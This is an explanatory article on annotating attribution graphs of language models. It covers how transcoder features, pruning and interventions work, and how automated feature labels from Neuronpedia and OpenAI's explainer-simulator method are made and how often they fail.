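# Automated feature labels as the starting point for annotating attribution graphs

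## What is an attribution graph, and what does a human annotator add to it?

An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output of a language model on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges give the direct effect of one piece on another. Anthropic introduced the method in its current form in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Software computes the graph, but it identifies the nodes only by number. Human annotators turn the graph into an explanation by deciding what the nodes respond to and which of them belong together.

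The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" recurs throughout this work. A model that continues with "Austin" might first identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital. Or it might link Dallas directly to Austin, having been trained on enough similar sentences. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model took.

### Features and transcoders

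A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with a large set of neurons.

Neurons look like the natural thing to label, but most of them are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers get around this with a sparse dictionary, a small network that rewrites the model's activity in terms of a much larger set of units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that accompanies an open-source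 library for building attribution graphs, give the general form. The dictionary takes a vector of activations *h* and computes

*z* = *f*(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

and then tries to reconstruct a target vector as *W*dec *z* + *b*dec. Each entry of *z* is a feature. The encoder *W*enc determines what makes the feature fire, and the decoder *W*dec determines what it writes back into the model. The function *f* rules out negative values. There are often 32 times as many features as entries in *h*, or more, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. The hope is that each feature that does fire then responds to one recognisable pattern.

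That hope is often stated as a fact. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as corresponding to a single human-understandable concept. Real features do not always fit this definition. For example, in a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

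The dictionaries behind most attribution graphs are transcoders, which learn to imitate MLP layers by predicting their outputs from their inputs. A single-layer transcoder does this for one layer. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features of the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the graph doesn't show those steps.

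In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas prompt without a dictionary, using the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons with high attribution scores. From these, the researchers hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that match Anthropic's. So single neurons are easier to interpret than the standard account suggests, but 23 neurons hand-picked from 257 don't show that neurons in general are easy to interpret.

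### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model built from features, which only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder, with 10 million features, matched the original's top next token on about half of a varied set of test prompts.

To study one particular output, they therefore build a local replacement model, which applies only to a single prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the error, which is the difference between the MLP layer's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze two things at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors. The local replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly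 by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way.

Freezing attention and rescaling makes the effect of one feature on the input of another linear, so it can be calculated by simple multiplication. However, the resulting graph shows what information attention moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly with "B". The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens following "(b)" but left out the interesting part, which was how the model identified 1945 as the right option.

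### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the reconstruction errors, and the candidate output tokens. A feature that fires at two positions has two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

For an edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t*, the weight is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

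where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the linear weight between the two, summed over every path that leads from the decoder of *s* to the encoder of *t* through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's pre-activation, the value it has before the function *f* decides whether it fires, is the sum of its incoming edges:

*h*(*t*) = Σ *A*(*s*→*t*), over all sources *s*

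In an example with invented numbers, a Dallas feature has an activation of 5 and its weight onto a Texas feature is 0.4, so the edge between them is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a feature for the word "state" contributes 1 and everything else contributes −0.5, the Texas feature's pre-activation is 2.5, and the feature fires if that exceeds its threshold. In the local replacement model, these contributions add up exactly to the pre-activation.

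The full graph is far too large to look at, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the software prunes it by influence. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *N*. Its square gives the strength of all two-step paths, its cube that of all three-step paths, and so on, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

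*B* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = (*I* − *N*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the candidate outputs, weighted by the probability of each output, and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default in Anthropic's version. A second pass does the same for edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a node that pushes hard against "Austin" ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard for it.

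Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes but often leaves hundreds, partly because the graph starts with so many. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features fire on each token, so a ten-token prompt starts with well over two thousand, and a tenth of that is still more than two hundred. Transcoders also split what a person would regard as one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts. Other features matter to the output but explain little about it, such as those that indicate that an arithmetic prompt is about numbers.

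The threshold greatly affects how many features are left to read. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their graphs had around 585 features at a threshold of 0.7 and 40 to 80 at 0.4. The Dallas graph had 42 at the lower threshold.

### What a person has to supply

Activations, edges and influence scores are computed, so two people who run the same code with the same settings on the same prompt get the same numbers. The code does not assign meanings to the features. In the Gemma graph for the Dallas prompt that Hanna and colleagues put online, one node is feature 15589 of layer 20 at token position 9, and it is a "Texas" node only because an annotator interpreted it that way. The annotator labels each feature, sorts the features into groups, names the groups, and writes the circuit account, which explains how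 the model got from the prompt to the output.

Labelling a feature starts from a display of two kinds of evidence. The first is the texts from a large corpus on which the feature fires most strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted. The second is the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. How useful each kind is depends on the type of feature.

Input features are common in early layers and fire on a specific token or a family of closely related ones. The example texts are usually enough to identify them, as when every highlighted token is "Dallas". "Say X" features are common in late layers and promote X as the next token. They fire before X appears, so the highlighted tokens can mislead, and the promoted tokens are the better guide. The text that follows the highlighted tokens can also mislead. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found, alongside the "say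 Austin" features, another late feature that is active where "Austin" is the likely next word but makes the model less likely to produce it. An annotator who looked only at the example texts could reasonably label that feature "say Austin".

Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take the most work to annotate. The annotator looks at the contexts in which a feature fires, its effect on the output, and its neighbours in the graph. A feature that receives input from "Dallas" and sends output to "say Austin" is more likely to be about Texas than the texts it fires on might suggest by themselves. One of the Texas features in the Claude graph fires on text about law and government in the state. The legal aspect is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt but could matter a good deal for another prompt.

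People make mistakes when they label features from example texts. Two-digit addition is a rare case where researchers can check a label completely, by running the model on all 10,000 possible sums and seeing when the feature fires. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many errors in their labels. For instance, they had labeled one feature as "sums ending in 5" because of what came next in the texts, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They concluded that labels are probably worse in less clear-cut areas, such as the many gradations of refusal.

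### Supernodes and the circuit account

Once the features have labels, the annotator groups them into supernodes, which are named groups of features that seem to play the same role on the prompt. The right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, given the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features fire on the word "Digital", each responding to different cases and contexts of the word. They go into one group because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three feed the same later nodes. The differences between them might matter on a prompt about digital cameras.

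Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts in which they fire, by their effect on the output or by their edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering algorithms but found none that covered the range of groupings they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge how coherent the groups are, which they did not measure. The subjectivity also affects the arrows in the finished diagram, because software computes the edge between two supernodes by combining the edges of their members. Moving a feature to another group can therefore change the arrows as well as the boxes.

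For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues drew a small diagram of the two-step route. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin" features, and both also promote the output "Austin" directly. The graph also contains the shortcut, as direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model uses both routes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, reports the same combination in Gemma-2-2B.

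### What an intervention tests

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by suppressing or amplifying chosen features while the original model runs and checking whether the other features and the output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any results, so they could not adjust either to fit what they found.

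The predictions held up on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas group with the features that play the same role in a parallel prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. In the neuron version, Arora and colleagues found that intervening on any of the six groups except "state" changed the model's top prediction.

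These results support the account as a whole, but they are a limited test of it. With attention frozen, an intervention on one feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the experiment reuses the same linear weights that produced the edge. Effects at the second step, and above all in the output, are more informative. Researchers also usually intervene on a whole supernode at once, often at strengths well outside the normal range, and Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A successful test is evidence that the group as a whole does roughly what its name suggests, but it doesn't show whether each feature in the group is labeled correctly.

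### How long annotation takes

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is "usually clear within 1–2 hours", with interventions taking additional time. Patel and colleagues cite this as one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph fully. That is a slightly stronger claim, since the overall picture can be clear before every node has a label. The estimate also applies only when the method works, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newcomers will probably be slower. A LessWrong forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, says its author spent several days annotating activations by hand for the Dallas example.

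Spending an hour or two on each graph is practical for a case study but not for anything larger. Anthropic released its tools to the public in May 2025, and by the time of the multi-laboratory review later that year, users of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and graphs, had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs. Annotating them all at that rate would take one person about three and a half to seven years of full-time work. Hanna and colleagues, whose library helped produce these graphs, describe labelling and grouping as "highly manual processes" that someone will have to find a way to scale.

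A language model can save annotators time by reading each feature's example texts and writing a short description in advance. Neuronpedia already provides such automated labels, and even Anthropic's researchers sometimes started from such labels. An annotator who opens a graph on Neuronpedia can start with a plausible phrase for each feature and decide whether to keep it, which is much quicker than reading the texts for several hundred features.

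## How are automated feature labels made?

An automated label is based on a large body of ordinary text, not on the prompt in the attribution graph. Software runs the model over this text, records how strongly the feature fires on each token, and keeps the passages where it fires most strongly. It then marks the tokens where the feature fires and asks a second language model to name the pattern the passages share. The answer becomes the label. Optionally, a language model then uses the label to predict where the feature fires, and the label is scored on the accuracy of those predictions.

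### The explainer and the simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. In one of its two roles, as the explainer, GPT-4 read excerpts that gave the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description. The explainer worked from strongly activating excerpts because these led to better labels than random ones, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

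As the simulator, GPT-4 received the label and a text without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The label score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. In an invented example, a feature's activations on the four words "Dallas is in Texas" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the label is "Texas" and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10, the correlation is 1 because the predictions are proportional to the real activations. If the label is "place names" and the simulator predicts 10, 0, 0 and 10, the correlation is 0.58.

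Correlation treats all errors alike, whether or not they matter to the model's output. Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring, which weighs errors by their consequences. They swapped the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL as it ran and measured how far its predictions of the next token moved. For comparison, they swapped in the neuron's average activation. The score is

score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

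where *D* is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the altered predictions and the original ones. At 1, the simulated activations work as well as the real ones. At 0, they work no better than a constant. Ablation scoring is expensive, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

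Most of the labels scored poorly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300. One reason is that neurons are often polysemantic, so no short label fits them. The neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. The team then searched that layer for directions, or combinations of neurons, that a short label could describe, and these averaged 0.718. They had optimised the directions for the score itself, which inflates the average, but the result still suggests that the same procedure should work better on features than on neurons.

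Simulation requires a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a test called detection that takes less compute. A language model reads the label and a mixture of texts, then tries to pick out the texts on which the feature fires.

Both kinds of score depend on the choice of test texts. A label that is too broad can still score well if the texts that don't activate the feature are random, because "place names" will match passages about Texas almost as well as "Texas" does. A correct label such as "say Austin" can also score badly, because a simulator may predict activity on the word "Austin" when the feature fires on the words before it.

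### Neuronpedia's older method

For its older labels, Neuronpedia used OpenAI's default prompts almost unchanged. It calls this method *oai_token-act-pair*, after the pairs of tokens and activations given to the explainer model. The labels tend to be wordy, for example "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". They also vary with the explainer model. For one feature of Gemma-2B, GPT-4o's label was "names of places or locations", while GPT-4o mini's was about economic agreements or negotiations.

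The main gap in this evidence, which OpenAI pointed out in 2023, is that activations show what makes a neuron fire but not what it does next. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely, or it might keep count of sentences. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to labels based only on activating texts. The gap matters most for "say X" features.

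### What the newer method adds

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced a new labelling method on 13 June 2025, in the same post that introduced attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. It is an attempt to replicate the labelling behind Anthropic's own graphs. The explainer now gets four things:

- the token on which the feature peaks in each text
- the token that comes immediately after each peak
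- the ten tokens that the feature promotes most
- the texts themselves, cut to 24 tokens around the peak

The promoted tokens come from the model's weights, with no text involved. EleutherAI, which also shows them to its explainer, computes them as

*p* = *W*U *d*

where *d* is the feature's decoder vector and *W*U is the matrix that the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The largest entries of *p* belong to the promoted tokens. The calculation covers only the direct route from the feature to the output and ignores whatever later layers do with its contribution. It therefore tends to be more informative for features near the end of the model.

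The list of following tokens is meant to identify "say X" features. If the explainer finds a pattern in that list, it must answer with "say" plus the pattern. Bills and colleagues had already experimented with "next token explanations" in 2023, and an interim Neuronpedia method of May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, had added the promoted tokens to the old prompt. The new method, *np_max-act-logits*, combines all this evidence and requires a very short answer. When a feature always peaks on the word "story", the label should be "story" and not "tokens related to the word 'story'".

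### Three relabelled features

Lin illustrated the change with three features from the Gemma-2-2B transcoders. In the feature numbers below, the layer comes before the colon. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the default labels under both methods, so the differences come from the evidence and instructions it was given.

The old label for feature 21:5943, "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code", was written without evidence about which tokens the feature promotes. The top ten listed on Neuronpedia are all cities, starting with Nairobi, London and Dublin. Gemini labeled the feature "cities" when it was given that list.

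The new label is much clearer, but it describes what the feature promotes, while the old one describes the texts it fires on. Both could be right, because the feature might fire in a mixture of contexts and push the model towards city names in all of them. An annotator who sees only "cities" can't tell whether the feature responds to cities or is a "say a city" feature.

The promoted tokens for feature 20:14110 don't help identify the feature. On Neuronpedia they include "RenderAtEndOf", a scrap of code, and "itſelf", spelled with the long *s* of old printed books. Under the old method, Gemini's label was "bracketed citation numbers within texts", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was no better: "citation numbers and reference identifiers in academic papers". The missing evidence was a separate list of the tokens after each peak. They were all "8", and the new label was "say 8", which now appears on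 the site as "say number 8".

The evidence for this label is weaker than its wording suggests. The ten tokens that feature 20:14110 promotes most do not include "8". The label is based on what came next in a few texts, and the same kind of evidence would mislead an annotator about the feature in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely. Feature 20:14110 may still promote "8" through later layers, which an intervention could check. But it fires on 4.6% of all tokens, far more than could plausibly come before an 8, so at best the label describes its strongest activations.

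The old label for feature 21:11060 was a 23-word description of references to two 1970s television shows, *The Six Million Dollar Man* and *The Bionic Woman*, and in particular their "bionic sound effects". Gemini had apparently mistaken the subject of a few texts for the meaning of the feature. The feature's promoted tokens include "sounds", "noises" and "loud", and when Gemini was given these as well, it wrote the label "sounds". The extra evidence wasn't strictly necessary, because GPT-4o mini had found the main idea from the activations alone, using the old method. Its label, which is also on Neuronpedia, begins "references to sound or auditory experiences".

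Lin chose these examples to demonstrate the method, so they show how the extra evidence can help but not how often it does.

### Which labels appear on graphs in 2026

Lin ran the new method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, the last ten of the model's 26 layers, and made the resulting labels the default text shown when a user hovers over a feature in a graph. For features in lower layers, Neuronpedia has used *np_max-act*, a simpler version without the promoted tokens.

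This still seems to be the arrangement in late 2026. As of 9 November 2026, no post title on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, mentions a different default, and feature pages from this year carry the same labels. Neuronpedia announced new labels for many Gemma features in November 2025, in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. These were written with a newer prompt for more capable explainers. But the list includes only sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activity at one point, and not the transcoders used in the graphs, which imitate an MLP layer.

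Other models and dictionaries have their own mixtures. The table gives examples that Neuronpedia displayed in late 2025 and 2026.

| Model and dictionary | Layer | Method | Example label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, single-layer transcoders | 8 | *np_max-act* | without |
| Gemma-2-2B, single-layer transcoders | 20 | *np_max-act-logits* | say number 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer transcoder | 0 | *np_max-act* | explains |
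| Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer transcoder | 20 | *np_max-act-logits* | Articles/code/data |
| Qwen3-4B, transcoders | 19 | *np_max-act* | database |
| Qwen3-4B, transcoders | 25 | *np_max-act-logits* | a |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoders | 3 | *np_acts-logits-general* | summarizing the key differences |
| Qwen3-1.7B, attention features | 27 | unknown | say "foot" |

In the first three dictionaries, only the labels in later layers use output evidence. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, Neuronpedia starts using it somewhere after layer 19 and no later than layer 25. Leaving it out of the earlier layers makes sense for input features, but it loses information. For example, the layer-0 feature labeled "explains" suppresses that word as the next token and promotes "what", "how" and "that". The label covers only the word on which the feature fires, and Neuronpedia lists the effects on the next token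 separately.

The Gemma 3 labels come from *np_acts-logits-general*, which gives the explainer the same kinds of evidence as *np_max-act-logits* but fewer instructions, leaving more to its judgement. This doesn't always work. One stored label is many paragraphs of reasoning in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never reaches an answer. The explainer can also have very little evidence. In this case it had ten peak tokens, four of which were "locked". Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a release of dictionaries for Gemma 3, mentions that Neuronpedia is adding attribution graphs for its transcoders, so labels of this kind will probably become seed labels too.

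The Qwen3-1.7B features come from a newer type of graph, whose nodes represent attention as well as MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) added these graphs in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Neuronpedia records neither the method nor the explainer for the attention nodes' labels, and notes that the labels were probably imported from elsewhere. One label is "[please specify it] => [please specify it]", which looks like an unfilled template.

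Scores are optional and often missing. Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" next to the labels of transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3, so an annotator has no score to help distinguish a well-supported label from a guess. Cost is one likely reason. Lin and Chanin (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that generating labels with a frontier model can be expensive and that scoring them costs even more.

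Lin and Chanin also describe a way to score labels that might take less compute. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which the first translates activations into text and the second translates the text back into activations. They give the first model a feature's vector and measure how similar the text it produces is to the existing label. They rate the better versions of this score no higher than "Works Okay+" and admit that they don't know why the approach sometimes works. They demonstrate it on a sparse autoencoder, not on the transcoders used in attribution graphs.

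### What the explainer does not see

All of these methods use only the strongest activations. For the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, Neuronpedia collected its examples from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. Feature 21:5943 fires on 3.2% of tokens, so it would fire about 100,000 times in a collection of that size, but the explainer receives only a handful of those activations.

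The layer-8 feature labeled "without" fires on 1.5% of tokens. The word is much rarer than that in English, so the label can account for only a small part of the feature's activity. The old label, "negative statements about gay people", is unlikely to account for more of it. Feature 25:4278 fires on 23% of tokens. Neuronpedia has two labels for it from the newer method, "Citations and numbers" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "say '8'" from GPT-5 mini. The feature promotes "Eight", but it promotes "Nine", "Seven" and "Fourteen" about as much. Neither label gives an annotator much idea of what the feature does on the 23% of tokens where it fires.

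The collection of texts also limits how good the labels can be. When Lin, Chanin and Hanna labelled a small model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code, the existing prompts produced labels such as "snippets of code". A new prompt gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". But ordinary code contains comments and names that the model had never learned, so the top texts made no sense, and even a better explainer would have found little in them. The researchers therefore had to simplify the Python examples as well.

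The newer method uses less context than a person can, so a feature that depends on something said a page earlier, such as the speaker's identity, may show no pattern in the 24 tokens around its peak. Lin acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because it favours short answers and often works from lists of tokens, but had not found a clear case when the method was released. For feature 20:13710, Neuronpedia gives the old label as "phrases describing a physical reaction to horror" and the new one as "in". The new label omits the important part if the feature fires on "in" only in frightening scenes, but if it fires on "in" generally, Gemini inferred too much from a few texts the first time. The labels alone don't show which is right. Neuronpedia also records that the newer method labelled feature 22:11858 only "random diverse topics", where the old label had listed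 music, storms and instrumentation.

Neuronpedia makes each label in advance, without evidence from the prompt under study, and shows the same label on every graph where the feature appears. The label describes the texts where the feature fires most strongly, but the feature may fire weakly on the Dallas prompt for reasons that have little to do with those texts.

The explainer also gets no information about the feature's neighbours in the graph. Two features might therefore both get the seed label "Texas" even though they receive input from different words and feed different parts of the graph.

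## How often are automated labels wrong?

There seems to be no published error rate for the automated labels on attribution graphs. The people who build the tools admit that labels fail but don't say how often. The closest available evidence is a test of older Neuronpedia labels for Gemma-2-2B, where roughly two in five failed to predict what would activate the feature. About one in three failed when the explainer also had evidence about the feature's effect on the output.

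Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as wrong. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". The label isn't exactly false, but it would lead readers to expect the feature to fire on text about clothing.

### What the developers admit

In a note to their methods paper of March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues write that they sometimes used automated labels "as a starting point" but "generally found human labels to be more reliable". They give no figures for the reliability of either. The human labels weren't always right either, since the team found many errors in its own labels for addition features.

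Ameisen and colleagues also remark, more reassuringly, that imperfect labels were still good enough to reveal a good deal of structure in the graphs. This remark follows a description of how researchers label the abstract features of the middle layers by hand, so it doesn't clearly support automated labels. They also don't say how imperfect a label can be before the structure disappears. Their other caveat about automation, that no automated method was sufficient, concerns the grouping of features and not their labels.

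Lin is blunter in the June 2025 announcement of Neuronpedia's new labelling method, writing that "there are many times when auto-interp fails to accurately label a feature". "Auto-interp" here means automated labelling in general. Lin gives no failure rate, so "many" could mean 5% or 50%. Lin also gives no figure for the new method's likely weakness, which is subtle patterns in longer texts.

Hanna and colleagues write that how best to evaluate automated labels "remains an open question". They also mention that their library provides labels written by a language model when used through Neuronpedia, but not when installed locally. Local users therefore have to start from the example texts.

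In their multi-laboratory review of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list the limitations of attribution graphs they found most notable. Transcoders can break up geometric structure in the model's representations, each graph covers only one prompt, and error nodes often block the path an annotator wants to trace. The list doesn't include wrong labels, but that doesn't mean the reviewers think labels are accurate, since all three problems would remain even if every label were perfect.

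### Predicting what activates a feature

One way to test a label is to write new sentences that fit it and see whether the feature fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with Neuronpedia's existing labels for sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 40 features per layer from each autoencoder, 4,160 in total. For each label, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's peak activation was higher, on average, in the first five.

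About 57% of the labels for residual stream features passed. This is low for such an easy test, since any difference in the right direction was enough. But a random label would probably pass much less than half the time, because most features would not activate on any of the ten sentences and a tie counts as a failure. So the labels do carry information. Some of the failures are also like the "belt" example, where the label is close but Gemini could not have guessed the exact phrase that activates the feature.

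FADE is a set of measures that separates some of these cases. Puri and colleagues applied it to 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, again using sparse autoencoders and Neuronpedia's labels. Their first measure, clarity, resembles the test above. GPT-4o mini writes texts that fit the label, and software compares the feature's activation on these with its activation on random texts:

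clarity = |2*P* − 1|

where *P* is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than the random one. If *P* is 50%, clarity is 0. A clarity of 0.43, the average for Neuronpedia's labels, corresponds to a *P* of about 72%.

The other two measures of activation start from real texts. The researchers select texts on which the feature fires at various strengths, and GPT-4o mini rates whether each one expresses the concept in the label. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity to compare the texts that do with the texts that don't. Purity is the average precision, a standard measure in search engines. Software ranks the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest and calculates

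purity = Σ (*r*(*j*) − *r*(*j*−1)) × *p*(*j*)

where *p*(*j*) is the share of texts above threshold *j* that match the label, and *r*(*j*) is the share of all matching texts that lie above it. Purity falls when the feature fires strongly on texts that have nothing to do with the label, as polysemantic features do.

| Source of the labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
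|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity is the lowest of the three scores in every row. Recognising a text that fits a label is easier than producing one from it. This is moderately good news for graph annotators, who already know that the feature fires on the prompt and want to know why. Purity is closer to that question than clarity is. But a purity of 0.60 still leaves many strong activations that the label doesn't explain. One feature in the study had a label about the word "each" and reacted strongly to that word, but also to many unrelated ones.

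The larger dictionary has worse labels on every measure. Puri and colleagues suspect that its features are narrower and therefore harder for the explainer to describe exactly. If labels keep getting worse as dictionaries grow, they may be worse still in attribution graphs of large models, since Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Better explainers improved clarity only up to a point. Clarity was 0.39 with the very small Llama-3.2-1B, 0.58 with GPT-4o mini and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Giving the explainer 50 activating texts instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. These models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but the small gain from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o suggests that the explainer's ability wasn't the main obstacle.

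Puri and colleagues also compared four layers of Gemma-2-2B, this time using neurons. Layer 12, in the middle of the model, had the lowest purity, at 0.43 compared with 0.61 for layer 20. They inspected 50 features from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic. The comparison favours layer 20 somewhat, because the team had tuned its method there. Still, the result fits what annotators report about the middle layers, where features take the most work to annotate and a reliable seed label would save the most time.

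The judge also makes mistakes. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 79% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept. Some apparent label errors are therefore probably rating errors.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

A label can be right about when a feature fires and still give an annotator the wrong idea of its role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war. It leads to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label that mentioned only business or only war would not be enough.

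To test for this, they amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features and asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of continuations matched the label. With Neuronpedia's labels for residual-stream features, GPT-4o mini chose the right set about 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based only on the tokens that a feature promotes did better here, at about 56%, but worse on the test with new sentences.

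Combining the two kinds of evidence improved both results. For Gemma-2-2B, the combined labels beat the best labels from a single kind of evidence by 6 to 10 percentage points, and about 67% of them passed the test with new sentences. Neuronpedia's newer method also combines them, so the labels on the later layers of today's graphs should be better than those Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, though it is unclear by how much. The features in that study also came from sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. The closest match to a transcoder is an autoencoder trained on an MLP layer, and for those autoencoders even the best labels matched the output only 45–50% of the time, compared with about 66% for the residual stream.

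The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the labels were similar. In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and in another 23%, the label based on outputs was a more general version of the other. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. So in more than half of the cases, an annotator who saw only one label would have missed something, even though that label had passed both tests.

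FADE has a measure for outputs too, called faithfulness. It compares how often the concept appears in the model's output when the feature is off with how often it appears at the most effective strength:

faithfulness = (best − off) / (1 − off)

with negative values counted as 0. In an invented example, a concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and in 28% at best, so the score is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2. That is about the average for Neuronpedia's labels, for which Puri and colleagues report 0.17 in one comparison and 0.21 in another. Labels based only on promoted tokens had the best result, at 0.29.

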